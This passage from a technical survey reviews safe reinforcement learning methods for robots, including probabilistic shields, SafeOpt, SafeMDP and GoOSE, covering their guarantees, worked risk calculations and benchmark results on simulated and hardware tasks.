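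The four constraints cover only policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and a policy that chooses randomly between actions can be better. In the example, a robot that always picks action c in s₁ and picks action a half the time in s₀ reaches the bad state with probability exactly 0.30. If a and c are the low-cost actions, this policy may have a lower cost than any of the three safe deterministic policies. Junges and colleagues outline an extension that allows a fixed number of mixtures per state.

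### Three benchmarks

Junges and colleagues tested the loop in simulation on three kinds of task. The first is the janitor grid described earlier. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill has to follow a straight line, and it is more likely to drift too far to the side at higher speeds. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without getting a message through to its controller. Its two communication channels are unreliable, and using them takes much more energy than moving.

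| Task | States | λ | True optimum | Rounds | Solver time (s) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 1 | 813 | 84 | 88.6 |
| | | | | 2 | 2,578 | 84 | 88.6 |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 1 | 41 | 715.4 | 717.1 |
| | | | | 13 | 306 | 715.9 | 716.5 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 1 | 304 | 964.8 | 968.2 |
| | | | | 8 | 738 | 965.6 | 966.7 |
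| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 113.3 |
| | | | | 3 | 105 | 0.3 | 57.3 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 1 | 15 | 0.42 | 163.1 |
| | | | | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 | 78.2 |

In the janitor task, the robot found the best safe policy in the first round, after 813 seconds of solver time. But the lower bound was still 84 after the second round, so the method couldn't confirm that the policy was optimal. In the line tasks, the bounds were within 0.4% of each other after one round.

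The larger explorer task went less well. After seven rounds, the best policy had a cost of 78.2, about 7% more than the true optimum of 72.9, and the lower bound was still 0.42. The bound was so low because it was computed over all policies, including an unsafe one in which the explorer never communicates and so uses very little energy. Junges and colleagues suggest computing the bound over safe policies only, which should make it much tighter.

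The computation is also slow for such small problems. By comparison, Wen and colleagues computed a permissive policy under an absolute rule for a game with 19,440 states in 300 seconds, though on a different task and computer.

Junges and colleagues also found that the number of allowed actions is a poor measure of the robot's freedom. If the permissive policy keeps the robot out of part of the grid, the solver can allow every action there without adding risk. A policy can therefore allow many actions while confining the robot to a few states, where it learns little about costs. Attempts to make the solver keep particular states reachable slowed it down drastically.

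### Failures add up over learning runs

The limit λ applies to one run, but a learning robot makes many. The calculations in this subsection are the author's own and don't come from Junges and colleagues. If each of N independent runs fails with probability λ, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ

A robot that keeps its chance of failure within λ = 0.01 in every run can still have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred learning runs. At the janitor task's limit of 0.1, that chance can reach 65% in ten runs, and a thousand practice crossings could include about a hundred collisions without breaking the rule.

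These figures are worst cases, since the allowed policies may be safer than the limit requires. But an engineer who cares about damage during training should set a limit on the total risk over all of training and divide it by the number of runs. To keep the total risk over a hundred runs at or below 1%, a limit of 0.01% per run is enough. This holds even if the runs aren't independent, because the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the runs' failure probabilities. Such a strict limit may forbid most of the risky actions whose costs the robot was supposed to measure.

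On hardware, the number of learning runs is therefore as important to safety as λ itself.

### Shields with a risk limit

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the search over permissive policies by judging each action locally. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability of failure the robot can still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if δ times this probability is no greater than the probability for the safest action. If the safest action carries a 2% risk and δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all actions. The safest action is always allowed, so the robot always has at least one action available.

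This rule limits the risk of each choice but not the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its run. At each of two earlier steps, it can act safely or take an action with an additional 10% risk of immediate failure. One risky action brings the total risk to 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both, because at each step it assumes safe behaviour from then on and compares a 19% risk for the risky action with 10% for the safe one. A robot that takes both risky actions would therefore break a 20% limit on total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make failure likely. They consider assuming the worst later choices instead, but this could leave the robot with no allowed action in some states.

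Such a shield can help even without a guarantee. Jansen and colleagues tested one in the video game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and computed the risk over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during 300 training games from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the learner still lost every game because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player.

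In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to deliver packages without colliding with other forklifts. A shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. The shielded forklift still failed in 29% of its runs, which is too often for a robot learning on real machinery.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also shows how much safety and reward can depend on how many steps ahead the shield looks. In one test, the robot chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other earns more but can end in a slip. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the robot took the risky road and failed in 40.1% of runs. When it looked ahead 100 steps, the robot took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

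Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs where no shield can allow every safe policy and still enforce the limit. In their example for a limit of 0.5, a robot ends up in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In each state, one action is harmless and the other leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the two states fails half the time, so it is within the limit. To allow every such policy, a shield must allow the bad action in both states, but then it also allows a policy that takes it in both and always fails.

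Suppose the robot is in s₁ and proposes the bad action. Whether its policy is safe depends on what it would have done in s₂, which it won't visit in this run. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a safe policy, but if it allows the bad action in both states, it lets through the policy that always fails. Memory of earlier steps doesn't help, because the robot never reached s₂.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that can't allow anything more without becoming unsafe. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the risky choices the robot proposed and adds those that keep the worst-case total within the limit. It must wait until the run is over because, in the two-state example, a shield that changed its rules during a run would allow the bad action in whichever state the robot reached, s₁ or s₂.

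They tested these shields on simulated agents, including some trained for reward alone. The table compares their online shield with an absolute shield and with a version of the δ rule that uses a fixed margin instead of a factor. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Task (reward-only agent) | Limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Fixed-margin δ-shield | Online shield |
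|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery, smaller | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.000 / 21% | 0.001 / 21% | 0.049 / 25% |
| Drone delivery, smaller | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.000 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Drone delivery, larger | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0.000 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |
| Battery management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.000 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% |

The online shield stayed within the limit in every case and was less restrictive than the absolute shield. The δ-shield did better in the larger drone task, but in two of the four rows it blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. The original rule with a factor did no better in these tasks. The safest policies in these tasks carry no risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the rule allowed no risky choices.

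The online shield has a drawback when the reward is unknown, because the order in which the robot proposes actions determines which ones the shield can allow later. A robot that doesn't yet know what its actions are worth may use up the permitted risk on the first risky actions it proposes, leaving none for a more rewarding action it discovers later.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by making the robot commit in advance to how it will divide its violation budget, which is the probability of failure it may still use. With each action, the robot assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the two-state example, a robot with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, which allows it to take the bad action in s₁ but not in s₂. It could also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each and take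 the bad action half the time.

The same method resolves the conflict between a and c. With a limit of 0.3, a robot that picks a reaches s₁ with probability 0.6, so it can have a budget of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 there. Picking c every time would require a budget of 0.6, but picking c half the time and d half the time requires only 0.5. If the robot picks b instead, its budget in s₁ can be as high as 0.75, so it can pick c every time.

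Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield admits is safe and that every safe policy has a counterpart that the shield admits. A shield that sees only past choices cannot achieve both, but it can if the robot also declares how it will divide its future risk. The robot then has more to learn, because the risk budget becomes part of the state and its division becomes part of the action. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout training when the safety-relevant dynamics are known, but warns that its larger state and action spaces may slow learning.

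### When the transition probabilities are unknown

All these calculations need transition probabilities. Certifying a 2% limit on failure, for example, requires some idea of how likely each transition is, whereas a rule that must hold with probability one can be checked in a finite MDP using only a list of possible transitions.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) shows what a robot can achieve when it knows the possible transitions and a minimum probability for each, but not the exact probabilities or the rewards. The rules include duties that the robot must fulfill repeatedly, forever. In one example, action a sometimes leads to a state that the robot has to keep visiting, while action b may earn more. The robot tries each action many times and estimates which is better. If b looks better, it repeats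 a cycle of K steps of b and one of a. It therefore visits the required state infinitely often with probability one, even if its estimates are wrong. If b earns 1 per step and a earns nothing, the robot loses only 1% of its average reward with K = 99.

For any chosen margin and confidence level, Křetínský and colleagues construct a policy with limited memory that fulfils the duty with probability one. With the chosen confidence, its average reward is within the margin of the best. With unlimited memory, the robot can fulfil the duty in every possible run, if any policy can. These results apply to parts of an MDP where the robot can always get back to any state, and a weaker form holds for other MDPs. A real robot that breaks a wheel during an experiment can't return to its earlier state.

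For limits between 0 and 1, the robot needs data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the robot to stay within its violation budget even under the worst transition probabilities in their estimated ranges, and these ranges shrink slowly. If a robot tries an action 100 times without failure, their formula gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the probability of failure, allowing a 5% chance that the bound is wrong. If 1,000 unknown transitions share that 5%, the bound rises to about 10%, and the robot needs 1,000 trials of the action without failure to lower it to about 1%.

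Their simulations used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the shields met the limit and the reward approached that of a robot with a perfect model. But the samples came from a simulator and covered every action, including dangerous ones. To collect the same data, a physical robot would first have to take the unsafe actions that the shield is meant to prevent.

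The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes while the robot learns. Under worst-case assumptions, the shield can't distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, so the robot may settle on the first route that looks acceptable and never learn that another is safer. To prevent this, the method makes the robot pick a random action in 5% of training steps, and the shield doesn't restrict these actions. In two of the five test environments, robots trained without these unshielded actions missed better routes.

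Even the cautious version of this shield isn't always safer. In a test where an aircraft had to avoid another aircraft that changed altitude at random, the final policy failed in 8.3% of runs, above the shield's 5% threshold. When no action met the threshold, the shield allowed the actions closest in safety to the safest one available. It also rated familiar actions as safer because it had more data on them, which kept the aircraft on a mediocre route.

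*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) presents an algorithm that needs no model. It estimates safety, task completion and reward separately. In each state, it keeps the actions that appear safest, narrows them to those that appear best for the task, and picks from these by reward. In the paper's test grid, the robot can take one of two routes. One goes through a cell where the robot must not stay for two steps in a row. This route always completes the task but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. The other route runs between two traps, and it never breaks the rule but completes the task with probability 0.64.

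A learner that maximizes the probability of both being safe and completing the task takes the first route, because 0.8 is greater than 0.64. The algorithm of Bozkurt and colleagues takes the other route because it ranks safety strictly above task success. This ranking is useful if nothing can compensate for a loss of safety. But if a 20% failure rate were acceptable, the ranking would give up 36 percentage points of task success for more safety than was required.

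The proof covers only the policy the algorithm eventually converges to. In the test, the robot trained for about 131,000 episodes of roughly 1,000 steps each, and at the start it chose half its actions at random from all those available, including unsafe ones. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) bounds the total shortfall in the probability of meeting the rule over all learning episodes. This is more informative than a proof of eventual convergence, but it doesn't limit the risk in any single episode.

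## Proofs when the robot must also learn where it is safe

The permissive policies and shields described so far start from a list of dangerous states or events. A rover on unmapped ground has no such list. The steepest slope it can climb is known, but it has to measure each slope from nearby.

The usual model is a safety function g that gives each state s a number. A state is safe if g(s) ≥ h, where h is a threshold set by the engineer. The robot measures g as it goes, with some error.

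### A safe start and a smooth function

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a robot's safety while it learns which states are safe. If the robot knows of no safe state, its first move may destroy it. If neighbouring states can have unrelated safety values, measuring some states gives no information about the next one. The methods in this section therefore assume a safe place to start and some similarity between states. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that its own method and several earlier ones for unknown environments depend on such similarity.

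The proofs below make two smoothness assumptions. The simpler one is a limit L on how fast g can change with distance. The other is a limit B on the function's norm, written ‖g‖, which measures how large and how rough the function is relative to the chosen kernel. The norm also limits how much two values can differ:

|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ ‖g‖ · √( k(x,x) − 2k(x,z) + k(z,z) )

Here k is the kernel. With the common kernel from the earlier slope example, scaled so that k(x,x) = 1, and a norm of at most 1, the function's values can differ by at most 0.10 between points a tenth of a length scale apart, and by at most 0.89 between points a full length scale apart. If the norm can be as large as 10, both limits are ten times as large. The engineer has to assume a value for B, because the function may be much rougher outside the safe region than the data collected inside it can show.

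### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches by trial for the best of a finite number of settings, such as combinations of controller parameters. In the original version, one unknown function is both the reward and the safety function, so the algorithm must find the highest reward without trying any setting whose reward is below the safety threshold h.

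Each round has four steps:

1. A Gaussian process gives every setting a confidence interval. The algorithm keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals, so the intervals never widen.
2. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x that is already in it satisfies l(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h, where l(x) is the lower end of the interval at x and d is distance.
3. The algorithm lists the safe settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set.
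4. It tries the setting on this list with the widest interval.

Suppose h is 0, L is 2, and the interval at setting C runs from 0.6 to 3.1. The certified margin at C is 0.6, and the function can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of C is safe. If the true value at C were 3.1, every setting within 1.55 would be safe. Measuring C may therefore enlarge the safe set if some settings within 1.55 of C are not yet certified.

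Now suppose the safe set also contains setting A, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.6, and setting B, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.1. Either A or B could be the best setting, but C can't be, because its upper end of 3.1 is below B's lower end of 3.6. SafeOpt still tries C next because C has the widest interval. If the new measurement raises C's lower end to 1.6, the certified distance grows from 0.3 to 0.8.

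A search that ignores expansion can get stuck, so trying C can be worthwhile even if it looks wasteful on reward alone. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They ran both on 100 random functions, with 100 safe starting points for each. SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable value on average, because the simpler rule sometimes neglected low-reward settings at the edge of the safe set that led to better ones. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the same problem in a more refined search for the best value alone. Once the best value no longer seems likely to lie near the edge, that search concentrates on the interior, even if the true safe optimum is still outside the safe set.

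SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, its best guess is within ε of the best value it could safely reach. The δ covers the whole experiment, whereas the limit λ in the previous section applied to each run separately.

The restriction to "safely reachable" settings is important. If controller gains from 1 to 3 and from 6 to 8 are safe but those in between are not, a search that starts at 2 never tries 7, even if 7 is the best setting. No algorithm that relies on this kind of certification could try 7 either, because it would first have to certify the unsafe gains in between.

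SafeOpt also performed well on recorded data, although real data fit its assumptions only approximately. In a test on film ratings, where a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below the average of all ratings, it very rarely made an unsafe recommendation. Robots usually need separate functions for reward and safety, which later versions of SafeOpt allow. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) builds on such a version, with one reward function and several safety functions, and still uses SafeOpt's division into possible optima and possible expanders.

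### Getting there and getting back

An engineer can switch from one controller setting to any other, but a rover has to drive to each place it measures and may not be able to drive back. Standard exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that every state is reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough.

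Their method allows only policies that let the robot recover, with high probability, from any state it visits, and it favours those that explore more. It also works when the robot's dynamics are uncertain. But it has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Sui and colleagues also note that a suitable policy doesn't always exist and that the method has no proof of convergence.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplify the problem by assuming that the robot knows exactly where each action leads. Only the safety function is unknown. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the robot enter a new state only if three conditions hold:

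- The measurements so far certify the state as safe.
- The robot can reach it from the states it could already visit.
- From there, the robot can return to those states without leaving certified ground.

For example, suppose a rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and a cell one metre away is 0.6 metres lower. The rover can drive down, but the climb back would be 31 degrees, so it may not enter the lower cell. If the rover then certifies a third cell that is next to both and halfway between them in height, it can return by two 17-degree climbs, so it may go down.

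SafeMDP chooses its targets as SafeOpt does, but only to enlarge the safe set, since it doesn't try to maximize a reward. The robot takes the shortest certified path to the most uncertain state that might extend the set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision.

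SafeMDP was tested in simulation on elevation data from Mars, covering 120 by 70 metres in one-metre cells. The area includes a hill the rover can't climb and a crater it can't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon got stuck. Another checked for a way back but ignored the slopes, and it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe climb. A version that didn't deliberately expand the known safe area stayed safe but explored only a small part of the terrain.

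This simulation didn't use the confidence bounds that the proof requires. For both SafeOpt and SafeMDP, the bounds extend √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300 · γ_t · log³(t/δ)

In this formula, t is the number of measurements and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about the function. With B = 1, γ_t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bounds after 100 measurements are about 1,150 standard deviations wide on each side, far too wide to certify anything useful. Turchetta and colleagues instead set β to 2, which by their formula makes the bounds 1.4 standard deviations wide on each side. If the model is right, a state that barely passes this test still has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They explain that they chose this value to aim for safety in each iteration separately, not over the whole run. The absence of unsafe actions is therefore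 evidence for the practical version of the algorithm on this terrain, but it doesn't test the theorem.

Later theory closed much of this gap. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) uses a formula that gives 2.5 standard deviations for the same values and a measurement noise of 0.1, and it uses 3 in its own tests. The result now depends mainly on B. If the true norm is 10 instead of 1, the formula requires 11.5 standard deviations.

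### When more safe ground isn't worth having

SafeMDP maps all the safe ground it can reach, but a robot with a task may need only some of it. For problems without movement, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents StageOpt, an algorithm that first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. The second stage can easily use any standard optimiser, but the first can use many trials exploring edges of the safe set that are irrelevant to finding the optimum.

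GoOSE, a 2019 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, expands the safe set only when the task requires it. A learning algorithm with no safety rules proposes a place to visit. If that place isn't certified as safe yet, GoOSE takes measurements at safe places that could help certify it, until it either succeeds or shows that certification is impossible at the chosen precision. If certification is impossible, the learning algorithm proposes another place.

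On 64 simulated route-finding tasks on Mars terrain, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to the goal, and its total exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. An older method's exploration cost was only 0.7% of SafeMDP's, but it needed 38.4% as many measurements as SafeMDP and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. GoOSE is designed to save measurements, so it is less suitable for a robot that mainly needs to limit its driving.

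Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treat the case where the robot knows neither its reward nor its safety function but knows where its actions lead. Despite the title, their safety limit applies at every step and not to an average. Like StageOpt, their algorithm expands the safe set first. The robot drives to places that might extend the set and measures both functions on the way. It then stays inside the certified region and chooses its route by

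J(s) = max [ μ(s′) + √α · σ(s′) + γ · J(s′) ]

The maximum is over the certified states s′ that the robot can move to next, μ and σ are the predicted reward and its standard deviation, and α sets the level of optimism. Once the region is fixed, the robot can plan for reward without considering uncertainty about safety.

Full expansion can take a long time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The algorithm assumes that every state that might be safe is safe. It assigns each certified state the lowest reward in its confidence interval and each uncertified state the highest, then calculates the best policy under these assumptions. If a robot following that policy from any certified state would never leave the certified region, the robot stops expanding, because leaving would not increase its reward even under the most favourable assumptions about the states outside.

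Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the best certified cell has a reward of at least 0.8. A robot in the neighbouring cell, at the edge of the region, can move there and stay, for a return of at least 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Beyond the edge there may be a cell with a reward of up to 0.9, but the robot has to cross uncertified cells with rewards of at most 0.3 to reach it. With one such cell in between, the best possible return is 0.3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, so expansion continues. With two, it is 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.86, which is less than 8, so the robot stops even though the distant cell may well have a higher reward.

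This test treats all states that have not been ruled out the same, whether they are almost certainly dangerous or almost certainly safe. A more practical version also uses the estimated probability that an uncertified state is safe, so the robot usually stops sooner, but the proof that the final reward is near the optimum no longer applies. The choice of version does not affect safety, because the robot stays in certified states with both.

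### What Wachi and Sui prove and measure

With probability at least 1 − Δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state, either while expanding or while collecting reward. With high probability, its policy is also near-optimal at all but a limited number of steps. Near-optimal here means close to the best policy inside the region that the robot could safely learn about.

Part of the shortfall shrinks as the robot takes measurements. The rest stays fixed at Δ times the largest possible return, so at Δ = 0.05 the theorem allows the robot to fall short by 5% of that maximum, however long it measures.

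The proof assumes the following:

- The number of states is finite, and each action has a single outcome that the robot knows.
- The robot starts in a set of states known to be safe.
- The safety function has a known limit on its slope, and both functions have known limits on their norms.
- The measurement noise is within known limits.

Wachi and Sui first tested the algorithm on a 20 × 20 grid with random reward and safety functions. It reached the optimal reward after it stopped expanding the safe region. SafeMDP earned less because it doesn't pursue reward, and an earlier method that seeks reward throughout sometimes got stuck at a local optimum. None of the methods took an unsafe action. But the robot could measure neighbouring cells as well as its own, so it could check a cell before entering it. The task would be harder for a robot that has to touch the ground to test it.

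The second test also used Mars terrain, this time a 40 × 30 grid on which slopes above 25 degrees were unsafe. The reward was an artificial smooth function. The table gives each method's reward as a share of what a robot could earn if it knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

| Method | Share of reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full expansion, then reward | 0.49 | 0 |
| Early stopping | 0.78 | 0 |
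| Practical early stopping | 0.81 | 0 |
| SafeMDP (expansion only) | 0.34 | 0 |
| Earlier method (reward throughout) | 0.59 | 0 |

Fully expanding the known safe region before pursuing reward did worse than the earlier method, which has no proof of near-optimal reward. Most of the benefit came from stopping that expansion early. The practical version did slightly better than the one with the proof, as its design would suggest, but the difference is small and comes from a single patch of terrain. All methods avoided unsafe actions, so the test compares them on reward and gives little evidence about which is safest.

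### Estimating reward from safe ground only

The robot measures reward only in states it has certified as safe, so it can only predict the reward of states it never certifies. This doesn't matter for driving, since the robot can't enter those states, but it uses these predictions to decide when to stop expanding the certified set.

In the synthetic test, the robot expects a reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 before any measurement. The length scale is two cells, and the upper bound is √3 = 1.73 standard deviations above the prediction. Suppose the robot measures a reward of 0.5 at the edge of the certified region and ignores measurement noise. One cell further out, the prediction is 0.44 and the upper bound is 1.26. Six cells out, the measurement has almost no influence, and the upper bound is 1.73.

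Unvisited ground therefore looks more promising the further away it is, and only discounting offsets this. The figure of 1.73 comes entirely from the engineer's initial assumptions. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.3, the bound for distant ground would be 0.52, and the robot would have little reason to look beyond a cell worth 0.5. It would still be safe, but it might settle in a poor region. If the engineer assumes too large a standard deviation, the robot keeps expanding long after it has found a good place.

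The safety measurements are one-sided too, because they come only from ground gentle enough to certify as safe. An engineer who fits the length scale to these data alone may conclude that the whole terrain is smooth. In the GoOSE tests, Turchetta and colleagues instead fitted their model to 1,000 noisy measurements from random locations on each map. On a real mission, these measurements could come from satellite images. Such data exist for Mars, but often not for the inside of a damaged building. The same difficulty arises in controller tuning, where badly chosen model settings have led to safety violations on real hardware.

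### Random movement and unknown objects

SafeMDP, GoOSE and the algorithm by Wachi and Sui all assume that the robot ends up exactly where it intended to go, but a rover on sand may slip sideways. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends this line of work to random movement, provided the robot knows the probability of each outcome.

Its grid version makes two of SafeMDP's conditions stricter. First, the robot must be able to return with probability one while staying on certified ground, however often it slips. The return has no deadline. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35, the robot has a 1.3% chance of still being outside after ten attempts, but zero chance of never returning. Second, the robot can make a move only if every cell where it might land is safe and allows a return. In the grid test, a robot that drives forward may end up diagonally to the left or right, so it can't use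 a corridor one cell wide between two craters.

In the grid test, the robot slipped more often than not, making its intended move with probability 0.35 and each of the two diagonal moves with probability 0.325. The comparison method was based on GoOSE, which ignores slipping, but it let the robot replan if its next intended cell looked unsafe. Further tests used continuous positions with random errors, and a simulated robot arm that had to push objects aside without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees.

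| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Ignores slipping | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | Ignores slipping | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | With relaxed bounds | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Ignores randomness | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Assumes less randomness | 81.8% | 3.6% |
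| | Assumes more randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

The gain over the comparison method is large in every test. However, zero violations in 80 independent trials is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The violations in the continuous test came mainly from poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. In the version with relaxed bounds, the robot narrows its confidence intervals by 1% whenever it can't find a new target, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. With this change, it reaches the goal more often but also breaks the limit more often.

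The continuous version must also account for the ground between measured positions. If both ends of a step are exactly at the limit, the safety value in the middle could exceed it by half the step length times the maximum slope, so the method lowers the limit by this amount. With a maximum slope of 2 per metre and half-metre steps, a limit of 4 becomes 3.5. But this version drops the requirement that the robot can always return, so it may get stuck.

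When the task involves objects, the method describes the arm's position relative to each one, so what the robot learns about pushing a can at a certain height and angle remains useful after the can moves. The method keeps a separate safety model for each object and judges safety by the object in the greatest danger. This approach assumes that the table is uniform and that objects don't significantly affect one another.

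The hardware trial used a Franka Panda arm with a spatula attached. The arm moved across a table in one-centimetre steps, past Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. The cans looked alike, so the arm had to push them to learn which would slide and which would tip. A camera tracked their angles. The arm reached the other side and kept every can within the limit in both an easy layout and a harder one with the cans closer together. A comparison arm that drove straight to the goal knocked cans over in both layouts.

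This shows that the method can work with real sensors and real contact, which the Mars simulations didn't test. Two layouts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and an arm that ignores safety is an easy method to beat. The trial also didn't involve an unknown reward, because the robot knew where its goal was. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* leaves the search for reward to a separate algorithm that proposes targets. The object version also doesn't guarantee a way back, because a can that the arm has pushed aside may block its return.

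## What theory says safe learning costs

The methods described so far keep a robot safe while it learns, but few of the proofs quantify the drawbacks. Learning theory measures three of them. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with the best safe policy. The trial count is the number of runs it needs before it can plan well. Violations measure how often and by how much it exceeds the safety limit while learning.

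Most results bound how fast regret grows, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. If regret grows in proportion to the number of steps T, the average loss per step does not shrink, but if it grows as √T, the average falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

### Accounts that offset harm

Suppose the safety cost c should stay at or below d = 0.2 at every step. A robot takes ten steps. Nine have a cost of 0.1 each, and one has a cost of 1 because the robot hits somebody. The total is 1.9, which is less than 10 × 0.2 = 2. Summing c − d over the ten steps shows no violation, because the nine low-cost steps offset the collision.

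Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, add up only the excesses:

V = Σ max(c − d, 0)

In this step-wise account, the careful steps add nothing and the collision adds 0.8.

Episodes below the limit can also offset episodes above it. Suppose a learner exceeds its limit by 0.4 in every odd episode and stays 0.4 below it in every even one. With offsetting, the total violation never rises above 0.4, but without it the total reaches 200 after 1,000 episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) bounds the total without offsetting, using a safety margin that shrinks during learning. This bound is nearly constant, but the bound on regret grows as T^(5/6) over T episodes. At a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000.

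An episode's total safety cost can be low even if one step is bad. Whether this matters depends on what the cost measures. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which can briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery doesn't run out. A limit on the total suits energy use, but for collisions, safety should be measured at each step.

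### The price of testing one action

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, study a learner that knows one safe action and must learn about the others. In each round, it assigns a probability to each action and uses those probabilities to pick one at random, and it must keep the expected safety cost within the limit.

Suppose the known action has a safety cost of 0.1, an untried action may cost up to 1, and the limit is 0.2. If the robot picks the untried action with probability p, it must satisfy

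0.1 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 0.2, so p ≤ 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11

The robot can try the new action in only one round out of nine, so ten trials take about ninety rounds. In the other eighty, it repeats an action it already knows.

The average number of rounds per trial of the new action depends heavily on the margin between the known action's cost and the limit. Each trial would take 81 rounds on average if the known action's cost were 0.19, but five if it were zero.

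The slowdown also shrinks as the robot gathers measurements. Pacchiano and colleagues bound an action's cost by its measured average plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n trials, where δ is the chance of error. Suppose δ is 0.001 and the new action's measured average is 0.1. The bound stays at its maximum of 1 for the first 17 trials, so the factor of nine applies only to these, which take about 150 rounds. After 100 trials the bound is 0.47, and the robot can pick the action 27% of the time. After about 1,380 trials it reaches 0.2, and the restriction ends. The 1,380 trials take about 2,600 rounds, nearly twice as many as without a limit.

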